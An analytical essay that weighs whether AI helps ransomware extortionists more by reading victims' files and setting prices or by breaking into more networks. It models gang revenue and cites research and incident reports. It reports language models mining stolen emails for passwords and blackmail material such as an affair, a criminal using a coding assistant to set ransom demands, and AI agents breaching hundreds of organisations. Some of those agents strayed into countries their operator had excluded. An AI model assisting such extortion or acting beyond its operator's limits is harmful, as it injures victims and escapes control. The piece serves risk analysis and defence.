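# Does AI help extortionists more through pricing and negotiation or through hacking?

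## How an extortion attack turns into money, and where AI could add to it

In cyber extortion, criminals take control of an organisation's computers or copy its files, then demand money to undo or limit the damage. The best-known form uses ransomware, software that encrypts the victim's files so that they can be opened only with a key the criminals hold. Victims usually pay in cryptocurrency, which leaves public traces. Chainalysis, a firm that follows those traces, estimated ransomware payments at $220 million in 2019 and $1.1 billion in 2023 (cited in *Showing the Receipts*, Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024).

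Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can help extortionists look for weaknesses in software, write plausible emails to employees, read through stolen archives and negotiate a price. It is not obvious which of these abilities brings criminals the most extra money, and the answer affects which kinds of misuse AI developers and defenders should work hardest to stop.

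### From access to payment

An extortion attack has two parts, intrusion and monetisation. Intrusion covers every step in taking control of the victim's systems or copying its data, whether the criminals get in through a technical attack or by deceiving staff. Monetisation covers everything done after that to turn the intrusion into money: reading the stolen data, setting the demand, applying pressure and bargaining. Different people often carry out the two parts, and some of them never meet.

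*Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, published in 2023 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with the National Crime Agency, describes this division of labour. It reports that most attacks begin before anyone has chosen a victim. Criminals gather access in bulk, either by scanning the internet for machines with known flaws or by buying stolen passwords, typically for under $100. They pick out the promising organisations later. Specialists called initial access brokers do much of this sorting. A broker checks that the access works, identifies the company behind it, estimates the size of its network and looks up its value in business registers and commercial databases. The broker then resells the access for thousands of dollars. Some victim profiling (working out what a victim can afford and what it most fears) therefore happens before any extortionist has opened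 a stolen file.

The buyer is usually an affiliate, a criminal who carries out attacks with a ransomware group's tools and shares the proceeds with it. The group writes the encryption software and runs the chat system and the leak site, a web page where it publishes the files of victims who refuse to pay. This arrangement is called ransomware as a service. The split varies widely. According to the NCSC, the group's share was about 45% until competition among groups pushed it down, while Cable and colleagues cite research finding that affiliates of LockBit, a large group, kept 80%. Conti, another large group, worked more like an ordinary firm and paid most of its attackers a salary plus commission. Affiliates and groups also cheat each other. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* that an affiliate of a group called The Gentlemen ran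 a parallel leak site while extorting about two dozen victims.

The attackers then set a price. Those using older mass-market ransomware asked every victim for the same fixed sum. *A Tale of Two Markets* (2022) describes how ransomware-as-a-service gangs instead negotiate over chat, with some affiliates using the victim's own financial documents to justify a higher figure. The first sum they ask for is the demand, and the sum finally paid is the settlement. *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of Conti, found that affiliates typically manage the negotiation. Some gangs leave it to separate chat operators. *Inside the world of ransomware*, by Northwave, a security firm that has dealt with many of these operators, says that they often did not know which company they were negotiating with. An operator who doesn't know who the victim is can hardly judge what it would pay, which is one reason to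 think that a model able to read the stolen files might be useful to a gang.

Most victims bring in outside help. Larger organisations often have standing contracts with emergency responders, or insurance that may cover the cost of the response and, under some policies, the ransom. A victim that considers paying often hires a professional negotiator, who contacts the attackers, finds out what they hold, checks whether backups or existing decryption tools would make payment unnecessary, negotiates the price, and buys and sends the cryptocurrency. Negotiation firms handle many cases. Earlier research that Cable and colleagues build on traced over 70% of the Conti payments it studied to one cluster of Bitcoin addresses, which probably belonged to a single negotiator. A first-time victim may therefore bargain through someone who has done it hundreds of times. The negotiator is usually, though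 perhaps not always, loyal to the victim. Krebs (2026), in *Feds Suspect Ransom Negotiator Ran ShinyHunters Extortion Site*, reports that US investigators suspect an executive at one negotiation firm of helping a gang operate the site where it pressed victims to pay.

After payment, the group and the affiliate divide the money and pass it through a series of exchanges to hide its origin. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) notes that academics have given the bargaining step rather little attention.

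### Encryption, stolen data, or both

Victims pay for different things depending on the threat. If the criminals only encrypt the systems, the victim pays for a key to restore them, which an organisation with sound backups doesn't need. Gangs responded with double extortion, in which they encrypt the systems and also threaten to publish data they copied beforehand, which backups can't prevent. In data-only extortion, the gang skips encryption and relies on the threat to publish.

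Gangs choose between these methods partly by sector. The NCSC observed them encrypting the systems of manufacturers and logistics companies, which stop working without their computers, and using data-only extortion against law firms and healthcare providers, where confidentiality matters more. Data-only extortion also takes less labour, because deploying encryption across a network is a lot of work. Coveware, which handles extortion cases for victims, describes a gang that has largely given up encryption in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). The gang's leaked chats, which Martin (2026) reviews in *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms*, show it tracking victims through stages named "chat", "offer", "contract" and "gold", as a sales department would. In one case, the entries rise from an opening offer of $100,000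 to a contract for $6 million.

Victims have less reason to pay for silence than for a decryption key, because they can see whether a key works but can't check that a thief has deleted every copy of a file. Paying also doesn't remove their legal duty to tell regulators and customers about the breach. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) judges that encryption has always been the more effective way to put pressure on victims, and predicts that some gangs will return to it.

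### Revenue, costs and uplift

A gang's revenue over some period is the product of three numbers:

R = N × p × a

Here N is the number of victims held to ransom, p is the share of them who pay anything (the payment rate), and a is the mean settlement among those who pay. In the third quarter of 2026, the median payment in Coveware's cases was $400,000, but a few large settlements pulled the mean up to just over $1 million, so multiplying by the median would miss most of the money. N and p must also describe the same set of victims. This is a problem when N comes from leak sites, as it usually does, because victims who paid generally do not appear on them.

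Profit is what remains after costs. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) adds up the ransom minus a handling cost for each victim who pays, then subtracts the fixed cost of running the malware. Modern gangs also spend money on victims who never pay, since they must buy access to them and often bargain with them for weeks. It is therefore more realistic to count the handling cost for everyone:

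Profit = N × (p × a − c) − F

In this version, c is the cost of access and bargaining per victim, and F is fixed costs such as servers or a newly discovered software flaw. It leaves out the split between group and affiliate because that split only moves money between criminals.

AI could change any of these terms. Its effect is best measured as uplift, the difference between what a criminal achieves with AI and what the same criminal would have achieved without it. Evidence that gangs use AI does not establish uplift. Bob McArdle, who directs cybercrime research at the security company TrendAI, said in November 2026 that some gangs had chatbots handling the opening stages of negotiation (Coker, 2026, *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years*). If a chatbot reaches the same settlement a human would have, the gang saves wages but its revenue uplift is zero. Comparing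 gangs that use AI with gangs that don't can also mislead, because the more skilled gangs may have adopted it sooner. A rise in total revenue from one year to the next could come from a new software flaw or a lull in arrests. But if a newcomer could not have attacked anyone without AI, all of that person's takings count as uplift.

Researchers can't observe the same criminal both with and without AI, so they have to estimate one side of the comparison. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did this for nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built a baseline from data on a period when criminals made little use of AI, then had estimators judge how access to AI systems of a given ability would change four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. Human experts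 supplied estimates for one kind of attack, and a language model simulating experts supplied them for all nine. The results are informed guesses about harm, which includes more than criminal income. But the method measures every estimated effect of AI against an explicit baseline, and it includes a way to divide the total effect among the four quantities.

### A worked example

Suppose that a gang without AI holds 100 organisations to ransom in a year, 20% of them pay, and the average settlement is $400,000. Its revenue is $8 million. Suppose that with AI the same gang reaches 150 victims, 22% pay, and the average settlement rises to $480,000. Its revenue is then $15.84 million, or 1.98 times as much. These figures are invented, though 20% and $400,000 are close to what Coveware sees.

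When the numbers are changed one at a time, the amount of the extra $7.84 million that comes from more victims depends on the order of the changes. The 50 additional victims add $4 million if they are counted first, but $5.28 million if they are counted after the payment rate and the settlement have risen. Logarithms remove this dependence on order because they turn a product into a sum. The logarithm of 1.98 is the sum of the logarithms of 1.5, 1.1 and 1.2, and each factor's share of that sum is its share of the gain.

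| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Natural logarithm | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims (N) | 100 | 150 | 1.50 | 0.4055 | 59% |
| Payment rate (p) | 20% | 22% | 1.10 | 0.0953 | 14% |
| Average settlement (a) | $400,000 | $480,000 | 1.20 | 0.1823 | 27% |
| Revenue (R) | $8.00m | $15.84m | 1.98 | 0.6831 | 100% |

Murray and colleagues use the same split. They start from Shapley values, a game theory rule that averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change, and show that the rule reduces to these logarithms when the factors are multiplied together. None of the four quantities was the main driver in all nine of their scenarios.

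A negotiator may raise the payment rate, but so may an intruder who gets deep enough into a network to destroy the backups. The table therefore does not divide neatly into 59% for hacking and 41% for pricing and negotiation.

### Why the split can mislead

Raising one of the three factors can also lower another. In *Economic Analysis of Ransomware*, a victim pays only if the price is no higher than its willingness to pay, meaning the most it would pay to avoid the threatened harm. If a gang raises every demand, some victims will therefore refuse. In the example, a 20% rise in the average settlement earns the gang nothing extra if the payment rate falls from 20% to 16.7%. Price discrimination, which means charging each victim according to its estimated willingness to pay, reduces this trade-off because a gang that knows each victim's limit can raise the demand only for those who would still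 pay.

More victims can also lower the share who pay, if the additional ones have less to lose or better advice. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026 and a fall in the number who paid. Multiplying today's revenue by the expected growth in break-ins would therefore overstate the gain.

The logarithmic split can also mislead when AI lowers costs. The gang without AI, which has 100 victims, could have another 200 small firms within its reach, of which 20% would pay $20,000 each, an average of $4,000 per firm. If access and bargaining cost $5,000 per firm, most of it staff time, the gang leaves them alone. If AI takes over the bargaining and cuts that cost to $1,000, the gang extorts all 200 and makes $600,000 more profit. Its victims triple to 300, its revenue rises from $8 million to $8.8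 million, and its average settlement falls to about $147,000. The split would credit the entire gain to the number of victims and show the average settlement as a heavy loss, although AI only made bargaining cheaper.

In Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenarios, AI increased the number of attackers going after small enterprises but hardly changed the number going after large ones. These estimates prove little by themselves, but they fit the idea that when the sums are small, costs determine whether an attack happens at all. A surge in small-enterprise victims is therefore weak evidence that AI has made hacking easier, unless we also know something about what the gangs spend on each case.

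### Three views and where they part

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known argument that AI helps extortionists most through profiling and pricing. A model can read every victim's files cheaply, so a gang can fit the threat and the demand to each one. The rival view is that AI helps most by increasing break-ins, because it makes access cheap and draws in new gangs. Its supporters can point to Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026), in which reported ransomware incidents rose 38% in one quarter. Coveware's case reports suggest a third view, that victims' reasons to pay limit both gains, because better demands and more victims don't make a thief's promise to delete data worth paying for.

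These views disagree about facts that researchers could in principle establish. The pricing view depends on gangs charging well below what victims would pay, because if they already charge close to that amount, better profiling can add little. The intrusion view depends on access being the main limit on gangs, and on additional victims paying about as readily as past ones. The third view depends on whether a well-informed extortionist can change a decision that the victim's lawyers, insurers and responders make largely on other grounds.

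## The view that AI's gain lies in reading victims and setting prices

The pricing view rests on the assumption that victims would pay more if a gang threatened them with what they feared most. Its evidence comes largely from experiments by Carlini and colleagues, who tested whether language models can find material for such threats in people's files.

### Broad or deep

They value an attack with a formula adapted from earlier work on the economics of ransomware:

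Value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to take over a machine. The formula has the same form as the one above for a gang's profit, except that a single term, profit per exploit, replaces the payment rate, the settlement and the handling cost. A gang can raise its profit per exploit by making a more frightening threat, by asking for more money, or just by spending less time on each case.

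Finding a usable flaw costs a lot up front, so a criminal has to use it on many people to earn the money back. With no time to study each victim, the criminal makes a threat that works on nearly everybody, which is to lock their files. A criminal who wants to study a victim must pick one rich enough to justify the effort, such as a bank. "An attacker can either go deep, or go wide, but not both," as Carlini and colleagues put it. They expect models to remove this constraint, because studying a victim takes mostly human labour. They also don't think unreliable models would spoil the business. If 10% of attempts fail because the model invented something, the criminal loses only 10% of the value.

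The trade-off describes attacks on home computers well, but gangs that extort companies already study their victims to some extent. Some affiliates quote a victim's own accounts during the negotiation, and access brokers use the victim's revenue to justify their asking price, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*. The uplift from a model is only what its reading adds to these existing practices.

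The argument that AI's gain lies in reading victims and setting prices is strongest for victims too small to justify paying a human reader. Suppose, using invented figures, that a week of a skilled reader's time costs a gang $3,000, that a model does the same reading for $50, and that a tailored threat adds 10% to the expected payment from a victim. A small firm with a 20% chance of paying $20,000 has an expected payment of $4,000, so tailoring adds $400, which covers the cost of the model but not of the human reader. For a larger firm with a 20% chance of paying $400,000, the expected payment is $80,000 and tailoring adds $8,000. The gang would have hired a reader for this firm anyway, so the model saves it $2,950 but raises its revenue only if the model finds things the reader would have missed. For large victims, the argument therefore depends on how much of the archive a human reader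 would have left unread.

### What the models found

Most of the tests used emails from Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001 after an accounting fraud. The collection holds half a million messages sent and received by 150 employees, and it represented an archive copied by a criminal.

Carlini and colleagues first searched the Enron emails for passwords, credit card numbers and social security numbers, comparing language models with a conventional data loss prevention tool, which companies use to spot sensitive data before it leaks. The tool found just over 300 passwords with a precision (the share of flagged items that are genuine) of just under 70%. A language model found over 600 with a precision above 95%. The tool cost $1.50 to run, and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. They estimate that the extra expense pays off if a password is worth more than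 40 cents to the criminal, assuming that removing the false hits costs nothing. They also warn that people email passwords to each other far less now than they did in Enron's day. Passwords are mainly useful for theft or for getting further into a network, and only indirectly for extortion.

The next test was closer to blackmail. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, all the emails of one employee at a time and asked it to describe the people the employee was writing to. The request did not mention affairs. The model identified one man's wife from messages about groceries and errands, and worked out from other messages that he was having an affair with a colleague. A keyword search would probably have missed this, because the evidence was spread over many ordinary emails. No other model they tried could do it reliably, and running this one over the whole collection would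 have cost several thousand dollars. The result may not carry over to a freshly stolen archive, because the Enron emails have been public for more than twenty years and the model's training data may have included them or writing about them.

For organisations, the recordings of Enron's phone calls are better evidence. A Google model transcribed 680 of them, about 23 hours of audio, and rated how damaging each one would be if it came out. It picked out three conversations that clearly incriminated the company. In one, staff seem to be arranging an unscheduled shutdown and looking for a reason to give for it. The run cost at most $15, or about 65 cents per hour of audio, whereas a person would have needed three working days just to listen. The secrets were the company's own, so it might have paid to keep them. But Enron was an unusually good place to look for wrongdoing, so most firms would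 yield less.

Language models can also read languages that a gang may not. The researchers translated 1,000 English documents, half of them containing passwords, into other languages. The conventional tool did about as well in French, German, Russian and Spanish as in English. In Japanese it found 233 passwords, roughly 100 fewer, and in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin only 21. The language model's count varied by no more than 6% between languages. This may matter more as extortion spreads. *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that North America's share of claimed victims fell from about 59% in the second half of 2025 to under half since July 2026, while Asia-Pacific and South America reached their highest shares since at least early 2024. No evidence links that shift to AI, but it does mean more victims whose files many gangs would struggle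 to read without help.

Scanned documents gave a similar result. In 83,741 pages that the US government released about the Kennedy assassination, a model found 708 genuine social security numbers, and conventional software found 142. The cost of finding a secret depends heavily on how rare secrets are in the material searched. Searching a million images from the web cost about $10,000, at about a cent per image. The model flagged 210 as financially sensitive, but only 12 were, so each sensitive financial document cost more than $800 to find.

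### What the reading costs

In May 2025 Carlini and colleagues conceded that all their attacks were probably too expensive to be profitable "for now". They were mostly thinking of attacks on personal computers. The average Enron employee in the collection has about 3,300 messages, which would take a person more than nine hours to read at ten seconds each. The model could read them for a few tens of dollars, so it was already competitive with human labour in many countries. The attack was unprofitable because any one mailbox was unlikely to contain something its owner would pay to hide.

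Searching even fifty million of a company's emails with the cheaper models would have cost about $10,000, far less than a possible payment of $400,000. Something other than the model's price therefore kept gangs from reading large victims' files in 2025, although the cheaper models could not follow relationships across a whole mailbox.

AI prices have fallen sharply since then. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost per question of scoring 75% fell 725-fold in under 18 months. The cost of a given level of ability falls about 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

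The table applies the 13-fold and 4.7-fold rates to three of the Enron tests over the 18 months from May 2025 to November 2026. It uses $3,000 for "several thousand dollars".

| Task | Cost in 2025 | If prices fell 4.7-fold a year | If prices fell 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search half a million emails for passwords | $100 | $10 | $2 |
| Work out the relationships of 150 employees | $3,000 | $290 | $64 |
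| Review 23 hours of phone calls | $15 | $1.50 | $0.32 |

These are extrapolations, and the true figures could differ a good deal. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full report behind the 13-fold estimate, measured prices on mathematics, science and games of skill, which are not much like reading email. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of about threefold to a thousandfold a year for other benchmarks and performance levels. Still, either rate in the table brings the cost of understanding one employee's mail down to $2 or less. At that price, even a firm with twenty staff is worth a gang's while, and the concession of May 2025 now offers little protection to anybody. The remaining expense is paying someone to check what the model flags before the gang bases a threat on it.

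### Cheap access and scarce readers

Supporters of the pricing view can also argue that if gangs can buy access to networks for very little, access is not what limits them, so an AI system that makes it even cheaper will not earn them much more.

Recent prices fit this. ZeroFox, a company that monitors criminal markets, puts the average price of lower-tier access at about $1,427 in early 2023 and below $500 by the third quarter of 2026 in its *2027 Threat Forecast*. Pogorelec reports that credentials for a domain administrator, which control a company's whole Windows network, averaged about $8,000. If one victim in five pays, a gang that buys at that price spends $40,000 on access for each payment it receives, a tenth of the $400,000 median in Coveware's cases.

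Total spending on access also looks small. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* cites Chainalysis figures showing that buyers paid access brokers about $14 million that year, while victims paid about $820 million in ransoms. That is less than two cents spent on access per dollar of ransom, though the comparison is loose because some gangs break in themselves and some buyers want access for other crimes.

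Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) seems to contradict all this, but most access is probably much cheaper than the average asking price it reports. That average was $113,275 across five criminal forums in the second half of 2025, up from $2,726 a year earlier. Much of the increase comes from adding DarkForums, where sellers ask for enormous sums and claim enormous victims. On RAMP, another forum new to the survey, the average was almost $6,400. These are also asking prices, not completed sales. If all 530 sale threads Rapid7 counted had sold at the average price, brokers would have taken $60 million in six months, more than four times what Chainalysis traced to them in the entire year. Still, some sellers do seem to be holding out for large victims. On Exploit, a long-established Russian-language forum, asking prices rose sixfold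 while the average revenue of the victims on offer fell.

Gangs also have more stolen data to read. Zscaler's *Ransomware Leverage is Growing by the Terabyte* describes data theft on the scale of terabytes, and gangs rely on stolen data more than they used to. In Unit 42's *Out of the Crypt*, attackers used encryption in 78% of the extortion cases from 2025, down from around 90% or more in earlier years. Reading Enron's half a million emails at ten seconds each would take one person about 35 weeks of full-time work. Few victims negotiate for that long, so a gang without an AI model would have to read only a sample.

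One weakness of the scarcity argument is that the cheap listings sell only a foothold. After buying a $500 login, the buyer still has to gain control of the network and copy the data, which is intrusion work that takes skilled people. Administrator credentials cost sixteen times as much largely because they spare the buyer some of that work. Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention firm that also found prices falling below $500, attributes the fall to an oversupply of access that is cheap "but operationally constrained". Gangs could therefore be short of good access even if a lot of poor access goes unsold.

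The low price of access might even be a result of AI. The Record reports a Chainalysis warning that AI, along with passwords harvested by malware, is industrialising the supply of access. If so, some of AI's help with break-ins has already happened and is reflected in the low prices that supporters of the pricing view cite.

### The paper's other half

Carlini and colleagues hold this view only in part, because half of their argument is that models will make it profitable to attack software that few people use. A flaw in a program with 10,000 users is easier to find than a flaw in one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so criminals concentrate on popular programs. Honest security researchers also neglect obscure programs, because the work brings them little money or credit. Many simple flaws therefore remain in these programs, where a model that can read large amounts of code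 at low cost could find them.

To test this, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet look for flaws in 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported possible flaws in 54. A check by hand found that 19 were real, three of them serious. The run cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, excluding the human checking. The researchers thought this was too much in 2025, given that companies with millions of users paid an average of about $500 for reports of the most common type of flaw in the test. At the rates in the table above, the same run would now cost between $6 and $26. This fall in prices strengthens the case for using AI to find more ways to break in about as much as the case for using it to read victims' files.

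The paper leans towards monetisation mainly because of its assessment that the models of early 2025 were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software. That assessment covers only one generation of models, so it is not a lasting reason to expect AI to help extortionists more through pricing than through hacking.

Reading victims also helps criminals break in. The researchers expect that a model with access to one person's mailbox could choose which of that person's contacts to deceive next and imitate the person's writing style. Gangs already do some of this by hand. Coveware warns that several study the profile pages of law firm partners before phoning to trick them. A model that profiles victims well could therefore raise the number of victims as well as the average settlement.

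A higher profit per exploit also doesn't necessarily mean a higher ransom. In another of the paper's tests, a model made a $500 transfer through an online bank account, without any extortion, for about $3 in computing costs.

### From a secret to a payment

None of the experiments measured payments. Carlini and colleagues worked with public archives and one researcher's own photographs, so no victim could refuse, bargain or call a lawyer. They showed that models find more than conventional software does, and considered it plausible that some of the findings would be worth money.

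The paper describes a criminal in control of somebody's personal computer, where the person with the secret is also the one who would pay. In a company, the person with the secret usually isn't the one who could pay a large ransom. An affair gives the gang a hold over one employee, but that employee can't authorise a ransom from the firm's account, and the firm may not much care. A firm is more likely to pay to hide something like the Enron phone calls, and the paper doesn't indicate how often an ordinary company's files contain such a thing.

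A gang might also lose money by telling victims exactly what it has found. Coveware estimates that about a quarter of the more than 100 organisations whose data the CL0P gang stole in 2021 paid. At the time, victims had little confidence that they could work out what thieves had taken. A gang that reads the files and describes them accurately removes that doubt. Victims with something terrible in their files may then pay more, but others will find out that they have little to fear. The gang could keep quiet about the contents whenever it finds nothing much, but victims and their negotiators would in time learn to treat a vague threat as a sign that it had found little.

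A data loss prevention tool is a weak baseline, because a criminal without a model can still do better than the tool by searching the files for a few hours. If the gang can set a price mostly from a handful of documents, such as the annual accounts, a person can find those quickly and the other half a million files add little. But the model adds a lot if the most useful leverage is in ordinary correspondence, as the affair was. The experiments don't show which is the case, because no human searched the same archive.

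In 2025 an extortionist used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to go through stolen financial records and help set demands, though nobody knows what the victims would have paid without it. Even when a gang knows what a victim fears, the gang or its model still has to bargain with the victim's negotiator to get a good payment.

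## The view that AI's gain lies in breaking into more organisations

The rival view is that AI helps extortionists more by letting them break into organisations they used to leave alone. Some of the models that insurers and companies use to estimate cyber risk assume that hackers have limited time, so small or little-known organisations are fairly safe. GuidePoint, a security firm that negotiates with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims, rejected that assumption in its report for the third quarter of 2026. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, quotes its conclusion: "Risk models that assume attacker effort is a limiting factor should be revisited." GuidePoint's reason is that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do part of the work of breaking in. It expects more frequent losses at organisations once too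 small or obscure to justify a hacker's time.

### Which victims effort protects

A gang profits from attacking a firm only if the expected payment is higher than the cost of breaking in and handling the case. The expected payment from the small firm in the earlier example is $4,000. If breaking in takes a skilled hacker two weeks at $3,000 a week, the gang spends $6,000 and loses money. If an AI agent does nine tenths of that work, the hacker's time costs $600 and the firm becomes a target. A larger firm with an expected payment of $80,000 was worth attacking at either cost.

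Each small victim brings in little money, though. The gang in the first example earned $8 million a year from 100 larger victims, and it would have to extort 2,000 small firms to earn another $8 million. Even in the record quarter that Pogorelec describes, all ransomware groups together listed fewer than 3,000 victims.

The argument is stronger if skilled hackers are scarce as well as expensive. A gang with five of them can attack only a limited number of firms a year, so it leaves some large, profitable ones alone. AI agents would let it attack those firms too. The rise of The Gentlemen gives this some support. The group went from no victims in August 2025 to 166 in the first quarter of 2026. *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (Check Point Research, 2026) attributes this growth partly to an existing stockpile of access to networks. If such a stockpile lets a new group grow that fast, other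 groups may well be short of networks they can enter.

### The PaperCut campaign

GuidePoint's most striking example comes from GreyNoise, a company that runs sensors across the internet to attract and observe attackers. GreyNoise's *AI Orchestrated Campaign Against PaperCut NG/MF* describes an attacker, probably Russian-speaking, who used AI to exploit flaws in PaperCut, a program organisations use to manage printing. PaperCut's maker published a warning about the flaws on 27 August 2026. The attacker began work on 31 August and took control of a first victim's server just under four hours later. The next day, hundreds of AI agents broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By 2 September they had compromised at least 440 installations at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

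The 26-second figure is weaker evidence of AI's contribution than it seems, because criminals could already attack hundreds of organisations through a single flaw with an ordinary script. CL0P stole data from more than 100 organisations in 2021. AI more plausibly made a difference in the four hours of preparation and in the later work inside each network, which a fixed script handles badly because networks differ.

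The agents were much less successful at that later work. They collected passwords from 280 of the 440 installations but gained administrator control of the whole network at only 12 organisations, about 3% of those identified. These takeovers took between 5 and 144 minutes. GreyNoise attributes delays of several days at some victims to the attacker's inaction, so the agents may have been able to take over more than 12.

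GreyNoise doesn't know whether the attacker meant to steal data, deploy ransomware or pass the access on to others. The campaign therefore shows a jump in compromised organisations, but not in N, the number of victims held to ransom. If the attacker had extorted only the 12 and 20% had paid, it would have received two or three payments. Extorting all 395 would have required hundreds of negotiations at once, many of them with schools, since education accounted for nearly half of the compromised installations. A gang would then run short of people to read files and bargain, so break-ins on this scale would also make AI more valuable in monetisation.

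The agents also attacked organisations in several countries that the attacker had told them to avoid. Such mistakes could be risky for a criminal in Russia. Krebs (2026) explains in *Who Runs the Ransomware Group ‘The Gentlemen?’* that the authorities there generally leave hackers alone as long as they spare Russian targets. Russia was on the attacker's list of countries to avoid, though GreyNoise recorded no victims there.

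Another campaign achieved far less. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* summarises Unit 42's investigation of an AI system that tried more than 460 targets and compromised none of them by itself. The attacker compromised all three confirmed victims manually. Unit 42 nevertheless thought the system had failed only narrowly, because it would have compromised the targets it tried to break into on its own if their default settings had been weaker.

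### Better exploits in 2026

An attacker breaking in through a software flaw needs to know of the flaw and have a working exploit for it. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting flaws, and gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence for both claims.

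Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of writing exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Mythos Preview often wrote exploits that let an attacker run any program on the target machine, which earlier models had rarely managed.

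The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. In April, the number of serious flaws on public record at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic's programme came with up to $100 million of free model use, and older models might have found the same flaws with the same money. The startup AISLE says some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. In curl, a data-transfer program that experts and AI tools had already checked heavily, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in this area is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better identifies which flaws are serious.

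For extortion, AI's progress in writing exploits matters more than its progress in finding flaws. Most attacks use known flaws that the victim has not yet patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). A criminal can therefore leave it to software makers to find the flaws. Axios also reports that Mythos wrote a set of exploits, at about $2,000 each, for gaining higher privileges on Windows machines. That cost is fixed, so a gang that used one such exploit on 100 victims would pay about $20 per victim.

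Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public, but that gives limited protection because attackers can use other developers' models. The PaperCut attacker used one from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Anthropic expects that writing exploits will take much less expertise as models this capable become more widespread. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview could exploit weakly protected systems in test networks with no active defences. A small firm with no security staff resembles those test networks more than a bank does, which fits GuidePoint's prediction about who will suffer the new losses.

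Defenders can use the same models. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, by a co-author of the Epoch AI review, argues that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers in finding flaws, but that slow patching will make 2026 and 2027 a difficult transition. Beazley Security reports that software makers and researchers published about 37,000 flaws in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 80% more than in the second. Microsoft issued more than 900 fixes in September, up from the 50 to 150 that used to be normal for a month. Most teams can't install that many in a month, and some attackers compare the old and new code to work out what each fix repaired.

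### How ransomware attacks begin

Attackers appear to be taking advantage of this backlog. They got in by exploiting a flaw in 28% of Beazley's ransomware cases in the third quarter, up from 14% in the second, while the share that began with stolen credentials fell from 67% to 47%. The 38% rise in reported incidents means that for every 100 in the second quarter, there were 138 in the third. If Beazley's shares hold for all of these incidents, the number that began with a flaw rose from 14 to about 39, which would account for about two thirds of the growth. Credential attacks would have fallen slightly, from 67 to 65.

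This is the best evidence that exploitation is adding victims, but it comes from one firm's cases over two quarters and doesn't show that the criminals used AI. Beazley investigated one intrusion that AI agents carried out almost entirely, using familiar techniques. Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*, reports that Rapid7 found AI involved in only 8% of the incidents it tracked. The true share may be higher, because an attacker can write an exploit with a model's help without leaving any trace of the model on the victim's machines. Defenders' use of AI could also explain part of the rise, since software makers are using it to find flaws faster than their customers can patch them.

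Most ransomware attacks still don't depend on exploits. According to Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 79% started with an identity-based approach, such as logging in with a stolen password. Phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving them access, remained the most common way in across the cases Johnson (2026) reviews in *IR trends Q3 2026*. In some of those cases, callers posed as the IT help desk. AI can help with deception too, but the exploit benchmarks don't measure how much.

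### What happens to the price of access

If AI makes break-ins easier, the access that brokers sell should lose value. Bob McArdle of TrendAI forecast this in November 2026. According to Coker, McArdle expects attackers with AI tools to compromise anything on the internet that is misconfigured or has a known flaw. He expects brokers to switch to selling privilege escalation, the step from a foothold to wider control of a network. The PaperCut campaign fits that forecast, because the attacker quickly gained hundreds of footholds but control of very few whole networks.

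Cheaper access would not make gangs much richer when they attack larger victims, because access already costs little compared with the ransom. But administrator credentials cost about $8,000, so buying them to attack the small firm with an expected payment of $4,000 would lose money. The forecast therefore implies a large gain in revenue only if AI gets gangs into networks to which nobody was selling access, or lowers the cost of full control enough to make small firms profitable.

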